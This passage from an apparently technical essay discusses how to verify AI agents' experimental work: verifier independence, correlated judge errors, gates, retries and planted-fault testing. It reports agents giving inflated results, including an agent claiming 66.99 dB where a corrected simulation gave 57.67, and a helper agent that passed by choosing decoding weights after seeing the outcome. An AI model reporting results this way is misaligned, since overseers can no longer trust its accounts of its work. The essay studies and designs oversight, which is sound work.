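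A better objective would have required the pattern to fit the new compound better than any known alternative, including versions with shared positions. If the data could not distinguish between the candidates, the gate should have returned "no verdict" and sent the sample for another measurement. Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool routinely uses two methods to identify the products of its robotic chemistry. Cooper explains in Chemistry World's *AI robots work together to perform autonomous synthesis and analysis* that relying on one method makes false positives and false negatives quite likely.

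The additional method has to be able to detect the difference in question. Measuring the proportions of the elements would not have settled the A-Lab dispute, because the ordered and disordered versions of a material can have the same composition.

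## Keeping the verifier independent of the agent

A verifier protects a result only if it can go wrong in different ways from the agent it checks. If the agent in the filtering experiment misreads the plan and then tests its code against that misreading, the code passes. Another model might catch the mistake, but it might also misread the plan in the same way.

### Independence in the standards

IEEE 1012, the standard for verifying and validating systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. *Technical* independence means the verifiers did not develop the product and work out the problem for themselves. *Managerial* independence means a separate organization decides what to check and reports its findings without asking the developers for permission. *Financial* independence means the developers do not control the verifiers' budget, so they cannot cut funding to stop an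 investigation they dislike.

DO-178C is less strict. At Level A, 33 of its 71 objectives require someone other than the author to do the checking, but that person can be a colleague on the same project.

Sion and April adapt the three kinds in IEEE 1012 to coding agents, and they carry over to experiments quite easily:

| IEEE 1012 | For an agent | In the filtering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Separate context: the verifier does not see the agent's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model | The judge gets the plan and the code, but not the agent's explanation of why the code is right |
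| Managerial | Separate control: the agent's own loop cannot start, configure or stop the verifier | The controller calls the judge with a fixed prompt, and the agent cannot ask again until it gets a pass |
| Financial | Separate incentive: the verifier gains nothing from the agent's success | Nobody tunes the judge to raise the number of experiments that finish |

Hiding the author's name from a judge does not make the judge independent. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its pilot, where a Claude-family judge read Claude-family text in both directions being compared.

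A verifier can also depend on the agent for its inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that was right on all 42 of its test cases but failed in use, because the model under test had split the problem into the wrong parts and passed them to the verifier. Sun and colleagues hid the agent's attempt from the model that writes the acceptance criteria, but two of their system's six misses still came from checks that relied on the state the agent had left behind. The controller should therefore keep its own copies of the plan and the artifact and give those to the verifier.

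### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, as software engineers learned from *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

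In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, mostly on a few geometric calculations.

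Nobody has to copy for this to happen. Suppose a randomly chosen programmer gets input *x* wrong with probability θ(x). Two programmers who work separately then both get a random input wrong with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model from the 1980s, the probability that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs. Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never meet.

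The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed the method with Liming Chen, and his colleagues objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed the method's development rules and had not screened the programs thoroughly enough. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. They were right that independence can't be taken for granted, since one program is enough to show that, but one program can't show how strongly failures coincide elsewhere. The experiment also had no verifiers, since all 27 programmers were builders.

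Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

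Voting still reduced the average number of failures on the million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. In the filtering experiment, the team could have three agents write the selection code and compare the three lists of documents. Any disagreement would expose an error, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the code was correct, because all three agents might keep unrated documents if the plan doesn't mention them.

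### A fresh context against another provider

Sion and April tested verifiers directly on three small Python web services, one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. Each service had ten requirements. They wrote the first service themselves and had models from Mistral and Qwen write the others. The services had 46 planted faults in total. Each fault was one small edit to a correct program, and the edited program passed the tests that the builder could see but failed a hidden set.

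The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each program and tests for it. Four kinds of verifier then wrote their own tests in a fresh context. Three used the same model as the builder, and the fourth used GPT-5.5. Sion and April ran each of the three services five times, for a total of 15 runs, and registered their two main hypotheses beforehand.

| Source of the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked once all tests could run |
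|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier that saw only the specification | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Verifier that saw the specification and the code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Verifier that saw the specification first, then the code | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| The same procedure with GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The fresh context helped the two-stage verifier, which detected 11 of the planted faults more often than the builder's tests did, detected one less often, and tied on 34 (p = 0.006). But there was no gain on the equipment service, where the builder's tests and all three same-model verifiers found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

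The builder understood the requirements but did not test all of them. On the payment service, for example, a key that prevents double charging has to belong to the user, not the login session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not detect a later change that broke it. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten opportunities, while the two-stage verifier caught them in six. An author tends to test what it was thinking about while writing, and a reader who starts from the specification thinks of other things to test.

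Reading the specification before the code also exposed gaps in the specification. Verifiers that did this raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In the filtering experiment, such a verifier might well ask, before anyone has written the filter, what should happen to a document without a rating.

Other evidence for a fresh context is mixed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found almost no benefit from a fresh context. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, a fresh session scored 28.6% and review within the original conversation scored 27.1%, but the difference was not significant.

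The false blocks in the table have two causes. The program that ran the tests called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments crashed, even on a correct program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They left these tests out of the detection rates, but the gate treated each crash as a failure. A builder exposed the defect by explaining why it rejected the complaints. A gate that returns "no verdict" when a check crashes would have avoided those blocks.

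Some verifiers also wrote incorrect tests, usually by requiring something the specification left open. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were incorrect, but a single failing test blocks a program. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being incorrect, a suite of 50 will block a correct program 39% of the time.

The builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs. Sion and April could therefore count how often the gate stopped sound work, but their detection rates come entirely from planted faults.

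### Why one pair of providers settles little

The verifier from another provider did worse than the builder's own model, detecting 13 faults less often and none more often (p = 0.0005). The study can't establish that changing providers is pointless.

Sion and April note that they compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was weaker at this job. It also used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with Claude's 126,000, so it may have done less work. I think the planted faults are a bigger problem. The best reason to use a verifier from a different provider is that a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make itself. None of the faults in this study came from the builder, so the study didn't test for this.

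A fairer test would have builders and verifiers from several providers check each other in every combination. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) comes close to this design. Six verifiers looked for failing cases in software that other agents had moved to a new platform. They found one in 33.9% of the work by models from their own family and 34.3% of the work by other models. Changing the verifier's model moved its success rate by about 30 points, while changing its prompt and effort moved it by about two.

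The work by Claude Opus in that benchmark was probably harder to break than the rest. Verifiers running Opus broke 41% of it and 65% of the other work, which looked like favoritism, but the other four verifiers also broke less of the Opus work, at 17% compared with 29%.

Song's experiment suggests that a second model can still help find errors. The 30 documents and programs, all generated by Claude Opus 4.6, contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Song is the only author and could not verify some of the records for Claude's reviews.

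An independent reviewer must also be accurate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers on pairs of programs. Each pair had one correct and one wrong program, written by the same author for the same request. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in more than 19% of pairs. The programs' errors may have been unusually hard to see from the information provided, but a gate that relied on any of these reviewers would have been almost useless.

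### When two judges miss the same fault

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In general, if each judge misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share they both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two judges each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. The second judge then catches only 40% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

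| Correlation of misses | Faults both judges miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Two judges' misses can have a correlation of 0.5 simply because some faults are harder to catch than others. If a fifth of the faults are hard, and each judge misses 77% of those but only 6% of the others, about 12% of all faults will get past both judges even if they never communicate.

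A correlation of this size is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops.

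All three papers convert the correlation, ρ, into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary by the same amount. For *n* judges, this is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Study | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
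| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would give only 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 effective votes. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

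The studies disagree on whether a different provider helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different providers. Frontier and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a bad judge can be independent because it makes so many mistakes of its own. A mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models in the table (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

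None of these tasks involved finding faults in an experiment, so the team should measure the correlation between the judges' errors on its own work. It could plant 100 faults and count how many both judges miss. About four shared misses would suggest that the errors are independent, and about 12 would suggest a correlation near 0.5.

Asking one verifier several times can add little accuracy if its errors have a common cause. In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect items. A single verdict scored 0.719, and a majority of five verdicts from a verifier whose errors had a common cause scored 0.722. A majority of five verifiers whose errors overlapped little scored 0.802.

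Hu and colleagues do not name these verifiers, and much of their study uses artificial data, so the exact scores deserve little weight. But the pattern matches the formula. Repeated verdicts show whether a judge is consistent, but a judge that misunderstands the plan can be wrong five times in a row.

### Recalculating from raw output

A verifier can avoid some of these shared errors by ignoring the agent's conclusions and working from the raw output. In Yoshioka (2026), *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, agents designed an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Each design agent worked in its own sandbox, and a supervising agent checked the results but gave no design advice. The supervisor disregarded the numbers the design agents reported, recalculated the signal quality from the simulated waveforms, and reran the checks on the physical layout. It also searched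 the tool logs for signs that an agent had read another's files.

The signal had to be at least 60 decibels stronger than the noise and distortion. One agent reported 66.99 decibels, but a corrected simulation gave 57.67, which means about 8.5 times as much noise and distortion relative to the signal as the agent had reported. The agent got its number from software that treated the coupling between neighboring wires as coupling to the ground, which made the circuit look better than it was.

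Recalculating from the agent's own waveforms would have reproduced the mistake. The supervisor's independent checks and a standard instruction to explain any gap between the circuit's performance before and after layout exposed it. The number was suspicious because the same circuit had reached only 65.99 decibels before layout, and real wiring normally makes the signal worse.

In another case, a helper agent reported a pass at 61.8 decibels just before the deadline. It had decoded the circuit's output with weights chosen after seeing the results, which a real chip could not use without calibration. When the supervisor applied the decoding rule used for the other designs, the circuit failed by 0.1 decibels. An agent in the filtering experiment could do something similar by changing how it scores ambiguous answers after seeing the 69.6% result.

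Yoshioka planted no errors for the supervisor to find, so nobody knows how many it missed. The supervisor also wrote the design agents' prompts and called in a stronger agent when one got stuck, so the supervisor and the design agents were not under fully separate control. A fixed program is a better choice if it can do the recalculation, because an agent cannot persuade it to accept a result.

Recalculating a result checks only the steps that the verifier repeats. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that anyone who sees only reports cannot distinguish independent confirmation from several copies of one source. If the filtered dataset contains benchmark questions, five separate recalculations from the saved answers will all return the same misleading 71.0%.

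### People as verifiers

A human reviewer has no stake in the agent's conversation and can question the purpose of the experiment. A person can also settle disagreements that neither model should decide alone. When a builder says that a verifier's test contradicts the specification, as happened in Sion and April's study, someone with authority over the specification can read both arguments and decide. That person needs to see the disputed test because they can't judge the disagreement from a "block" verdict alone.

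Human reviewers are not automatically independent of each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes the shared failures of Knight and Leveson's programmers to similar training. Two specialists from the same research group may likewise overlook the same weakness in a benchmark.

The more pressing problem is the number of decisions to review. In an audit by Hu and colleagues, people took 2.2 to 3.4 minutes to judge each item. At that speed, 400 gate decisions would take 15 to 23 hours, and research plans take much longer to read than those items. A reviewer with two hours a day must skip most of the decisions or skim them.

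Many teams would have a judge screen the work first and send a person only the artifacts it flags. This reduces false blocks, because the person can overrule a mistaken flag, but it doesn't reduce false passes. If the judge misses 20% of the faults, the person never sees them, so the two together miss at least 20% however carefully the person reads. Also sending the person a random sample of the accepted artifacts would catch only a few of the missed faults, but it would show the team roughly how often the judge accepts faulty work.

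The person should also reach a verdict before seeing the judge's. Hu and colleagues' reviewers did not see the combined verdict until they had finished. Someone who reads "passed, no issues found" first is likely to look less carefully, and the second check then depends on the first.

Reviewers' skill is harder to protect. Yoshioka cites Lisanne Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people with the hardest monitoring while taking away the daily work that taught them to do it. A team member who no longer writes filters will slowly get worse at spotting a bad one. Airports address a related problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners watch. The controller could add a few artifacts with known faults to the review queue, which would give reviewers practice and show the team when reviewers have stopped reading.

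## How errors pass through a chain of gates

A team can work out roughly how often a whole experiment will be sound if it has estimates of how often the agent gets a step right and of the gates' false-pass and false-block rates.

Suppose the agent gets each of the six steps in the filtering experiment right 95% of the time when its inputs are correct. Without gates, it gets all six right in 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of experiments, and nothing distinguishes these from the 26% that contain an error.

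### What six gates buy

Now put a gate after every step. Let *r* be the chance that the agent produces a sound artifact, *a* the share of faulty artifacts that the gate accepts, and *b* the share of sound artifacts that it blocks. An artifact is sound and accepted with probability r(1 − b), and faulty and accepted with probability (1 − r)a. The chance that an accepted artifact is sound is therefore

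r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a].

If a gate passes 20% of unsound artifacts and blocks 5% of sound ones, the chance that an artifact that passes is sound is 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.01), or 98.9%. If all six artifacts pass, the chance that all six are sound is 0.989⁶, or about 94%.

What the team gets out of this depends on what the controller does after a rejection:

| Set-up | Accepted and sound | Accepted with a fault | Stopped |
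|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Gates, one attempt per step | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Gates, up to three attempts per step | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |

If the controller gives up at the first rejection, the team gets fewer sound experiments than it would without gates, although it can trust them more. Retries recover nearly all the lost work, as long as each new attempt also has a 95% chance of being right.

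### Retries on a step the agent usually gets wrong

Suppose instead that the agent gets a step right only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are sound, and the same gate accepts 95 of them. The other 900 are faulty, and the gate accepts 180 of them. Only 95 of the 275 accepted artifacts, or 35%, are sound. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, it needs 3.6 attempts on average and ends with a faulty artifact about two times out of three. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that something passes but not the chance that an accepted artifact is sound.

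*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how a verifier's false passes limit the value of repeated attempts on short programming tasks. A model wrote solutions until one passed the benchmark's ordinary unit tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether that solution was correct. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed only the ordinary tests, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts. The models are old, but the limit on accuracy comes from wrong solutions that pass the ordinary tests, and a newer model raises it only by being right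 more often.

Solutions accepted on later attempts were also more likely to be wrong, even though each attempt was a fresh sample. Easy tasks pass early, so the tasks left for later attempts are mostly hard. The table below applies Stroebl and colleagues' model of this effect to two cases. One is invented and uses the same gate as before, with an agent that is right 95% of the time on nine steps out of ten and 10% of the time on the rest. The other uses their measured values for Llama 3.1 8B, where unit tests accepted a quarter of the wrong solutions.

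| Accepted on attempt | Sound, invented agent | Correct, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 84% |
| 2 | 85% | 58% |
| 3 | 54% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 38% |

An artifact that passes on the third attempt is thus about equally likely to be faulty or sound. The controller should record the attempt number with every verdict, and a person should review any artifact accepted after two rejections.

A judge creates a further risk because it can give different verdicts on the same file. If it accepts a particular faulty file 20% of the time, submitting that file three times gives it a 49% chance of getting through. The controller can prevent this by refusing any file whose hash matches that of a previously rejected file.

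These formulas apply to attempts that start afresh, but an agent that repairs its work usually has the rejected version in its context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The prompts included one or two failed solutions, with instructions to check them before writing a new one. In mathematics, most open-weight models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than without the failed solutions. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one problem set. Its accuracy also declined as it revised its own answers over several rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote among fresh attempts kept improving.

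Telling the models that the failed solution was wrong did not solve the problem. However, the warning didn't identify the error, so a specific finding such as "212 documents have no rating" may help more. For a small fault in a script, it still makes sense to edit the script first. If the same step fails twice, the controller could start a new session with the plan and the gate's findings but without the rejected work.

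Knowing when to abandon a run is also hard. In Shen and colleagues' coding tests, expected success rose from 44% to 57% when a run was abandoned as soon as a fresh one was clearly more likely to succeed. Starting over at the step where a judge saw the first mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points.

### Errors that make later errors more likely

The 74% figure depends only on how often the agent fails a step when all earlier steps are correct, so errors in different steps don't have to be independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same point about its own formula for long chains of reasoning. A team should therefore measure the 95% on steps with sound inputs, because an average over all steps would include errors caused by earlier ones.

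The 94% figure also assumes that a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of passing later gates. With one attempt per step, the figure would fall to 92% if a fault that escaped its own gate always passed the rest. This could happen if every later check relied on the same misreading of the plan, for example. The figure would rise to almost 99% if every later gate had its own 80% chance of catching the fault. A check against the original question, such as the one on the final claim, is useful partly because it can catch faults that earlier gates missed.

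A bigger problem is that a rejected attempt can affect later steps even after the agent replaces it, because the mistake stays in the agent's context. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* analyzes, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error, 2.87 times as high. Some of the difference may arise because errors cluster in the harder or later parts of a task. But if a rejected first attempt at the plan raised the error rate of the other five steps by that factor, from 5% to about 14%, the chance that an accepted experiment is sound would fall from 94% to 83%.

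Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors cause new ones by editing the models' history. At each turn, a model looked up a number and added it to a running total. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into its earlier answers, the less accurate it was at turn 100. They counted only new mistakes, so carrying a wrong total forward correctly did not lower the score. Larger models handled long histories better, but the inserted errors still reduced their accuracy.

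*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a similar test in which a small model numbered the records it processed. Serval raised one of the model's numbers by 10, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong value. When the correct count came before each new message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

Newer models seem less vulnerable to earlier errors, but the evidence is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found no effect in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the open-weight models that lost accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' tests also reason before answering, so reasoning alone does not reliably prevent the problem. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points in those tests and Gemini 3 Pro about 4, but these results cover only mathematics problems and failed solutions written by other models. Both models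 date from 2025, and neither result shows how an agent responds to its own mistakes over days of work.

A controller can avoid much of the risk by starting each step in a new session that contains the accepted artifacts but no record of rejected attempts. It should also supply exact values, such as the rating cut-off and the number of documents, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its memory of them.

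A run can reach the right answer despite errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. The chance of a correct answer is therefore higher than the chance that all six steps are sound, but a team that doesn't know the answer can't tell which errors were harmless.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that avoids long histories. It splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each one to a new model call, which receives only the instructions and the current state. The system was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰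 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the solution.

MAKER decides each move by a vote. It keeps asking the model until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call gives the right answer with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

Without voting, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would probably make a mistake within 700 moves. With a required lead of k = 3 votes, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9%. If the model is right only 99% of the time, that chance drops to 34% with k = 3, but k = 4 raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

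Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER completed all the moves without an error. It also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. Discarding them mattered because the formula assumes independent errors, and when long answers were allowed, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

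MAKER had no answer key, so it relied on agreement between answers instead. This works if the correct answer is the most common one and a program can recognize two correct answers as the same. Every prompt also included a strategy for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested the model's ability to follow a method rather than find one.

Much of an experiment doesn't meet these conditions. Five correct versions of the filter's code would differ in almost every line, so no version would lead the vote. Comparing their outputs instead would help only if most versions are right. If 60% of the versions wrongly kept unrated documents, voting with k = 3 would cut the chance of the right outcome from 40% to 23%.

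Voting could help with a narrow task, such as extracting the chosen option from each of the model's 1,000 written benchmark answers. But the team should try ordinary code first, because a short program may be enough, as it is for the Towers of Hanoi.

### Where to place gates

A gate is worth having if the waste it prevents costs more than the gate itself. Let *L* be the cost of the later work that a fault would waste, *c* the cost of the check, and *d* the cost of sorting out a false block. The gate pays for itself on average if

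(1 − r)(1 − a)L > c + r × b × d.

Suppose the five training runs cost $3,000, a judge's check of the dataset costs $5, and resolving a false block costs $50. With the same error rates as before, the gate saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $3,000 = $120 and costs about $7. If the gate came after the training, the $3,000 would already be spent.

Adding a human reviewer who charges $150 and catches half of the remaining faults would save only about $16 in wasted training, because 1.1% of the accepted datasets are faulty. But if the result will decide how the team spends $1 million on a larger model, the same review would save nearly $5,500.

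Faults are also harder to trace once more work depends on them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could find the step where a failed run first went wrong. The two open-weight models found the exact step in only 18% and 19% of the software-engineering runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. A gate directly after each step narrows the search to that step.

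*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for early checks. Its system studies an existing agent's failures, proposes changes and keeps those that improve the agent's results. All the checks it kept acted early. One compared a note with its source before the agent saved it to memory, and another required a test script before the agent first edited a file. Vestrum also tried reviewers that went over every finished answer, but they spoiled nine correct answers and repaired five wrong ones on one benchmark, and spoiled six and repaired two on another. These counts are small enough that the differences could be due to chance, and the reviewers could change answers, whereas a gate only blocks them.

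Reviewing mostly correct work can backfire because a gate may reject more correct artifacts than faulty ones. When the agent is right 95% of the time, the example gate wrongly blocks 4.75% of all artifacts and rightly blocks 4%, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. If the accepted artifacts then go through a second, independent gate with the same error rates, 85% of the second gate's rejections will be mistakes.

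False blocks also accumulate within a gate. If an artifact must pass 20 checks and each wrongly fails 5% of sound work, a sound artifact fails at least one 64% of the time. At 0.5% per check, this drops to 10%. A team can therefore add many well-tested deterministic checks to a gate, but only a few judges.

Some problems that a gate finds don't justify stopping the work. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) describes agents that estimate the dimensions of a steel bracket from a photograph and calculate whether it will bear a load. Four gates check the digital model of the bracket, the numerical accuracy, whether the results fall within calculated bounds, and compliance with the engineering code. Besides pass and reject, a gate can return a "conditional pass", which lets the work continue but leaves a warning that an engineer must resolve before signing the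 report.

This reduces unnecessary stops, but it suits only faults that somebody can still correct at the end. The bracket's true dimensions can't be determined from a single photograph, so a wrong early estimate could pass all four gates if the later calculations were consistent with it. Wilke therefore had to measure the real bracket afterwards.

### Measuring a gate with planted faults

The 20% and 5% in these calculations are invented. A team can measure the false-pass rate of its own gates by planting faults, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a gate catches all 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 83% to 100%, so it could still be missing about one fault in six.

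The next table shows how precise the estimate becomes if the gate misses 20% of the planted faults. The last column gives the chance that an experiment is sound after passing six such gates, assuming the agent is right 95% of the time at each step.

| Planted faults | Missed | 95% interval for the false-pass rate | All six steps sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% | 87% to 97% |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% | 90% to 96% |
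| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% | 91% to 96% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% | 92% to 95% |

About 100 planted faults are enough for most purposes, and using 400 only halves the width of the confidence interval. To show with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 5% of faults, the team needs to plant at least 59 faults and the gate needs to catch all of them.

The faults have to differ from one another, because a hundred benchmark questions copied word for word into the dataset test only one ability. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) inserted errors into chains of medical reasoning and found that their type and position strongly affected the evaluators' scores. Errors near the end lowered the scores more than errors near the beginning, so a test with only late faults could make a judge look better than it is. The best source of realistic faults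 is the team's own record of past mistakes, especially those that a gate missed.

The team also needs sound artifacts, to measure false blocks. Shen and colleagues included ten successful coding runs among the failed ones that they gave to their judges, and had a person and Claude Opus 5.5 label a subset of the runs under the same rules:

| Reviewer | Failed runs with no mistake reported | Successful runs with a mistake reported |
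|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

A test with only failed runs would have made the two GPT-6 models look almost perfect, because it could not have revealed their false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected. Ten successful runs are also too few for a precise estimate, since the interval for 8 out of 10 is 49% to 94%. The team should therefore test its gate on about as many sound artifacts as faulty ones. If a gate blocks 5 out of 100 sound artifacts, its false-block rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

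Once the team knows both error rates, it can estimate how reliable the agent is from the gate's ordinary log. If the gate accepts a share *P* of first attempts, then

r = (P − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the running example, the gate accepts 91.25% of first attempts, which gives r = 95%. If the acceptance rate fell to 50% on a new kind of experiment while the gate worked as well as before, r would be only 40%, and 76% of accepted artifacts would be sound instead of 98.9%. The estimate of r depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. If real faults are harder to detect, the estimate will overstate the agent's reliability.

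## Qualifying the agent itself: tool qualification, coverage, reliability claims and assurance cases

If an agent appears from the gate logs to get 95% of its steps right, the team may want to trust it and drop some checks. Safety engineers face the same choice with compilers, code generators and test programs, any of which can put a mistake into an aircraft or overlook one. They can qualify the tool, measure how thoroughly tests exercise its code, count its failure-free runs, or write out the argument for trusting it. Each method relies on assumptions that may not hold for a language model.

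### When a tool needs qualification

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires a company to qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. Most compilers escape this because engineers test the compiled program anyway. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work for five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and on what the tool could do to it:

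| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D | Equivalent in the filtering experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 | The agent writes the selection code and nobody checks it |
| Miss an error, when the company relies on the tool to skip some other process too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | The team stops reading sample documents because the text search found no matches |
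| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | The text search for benchmark questions |

At TQL-5, the company qualifies the tool as a black box. It writes down what the tool must do in its project, records the version and the computing environment, and tests the tool in that environment. TQL-4 requires more information about how the developer specified and verified the tool. From TQL-3 upward, the evidence must also cover the tool's detailed requirements and source code, and TQL-1 is about as demanding as the rules for Level A flight software.

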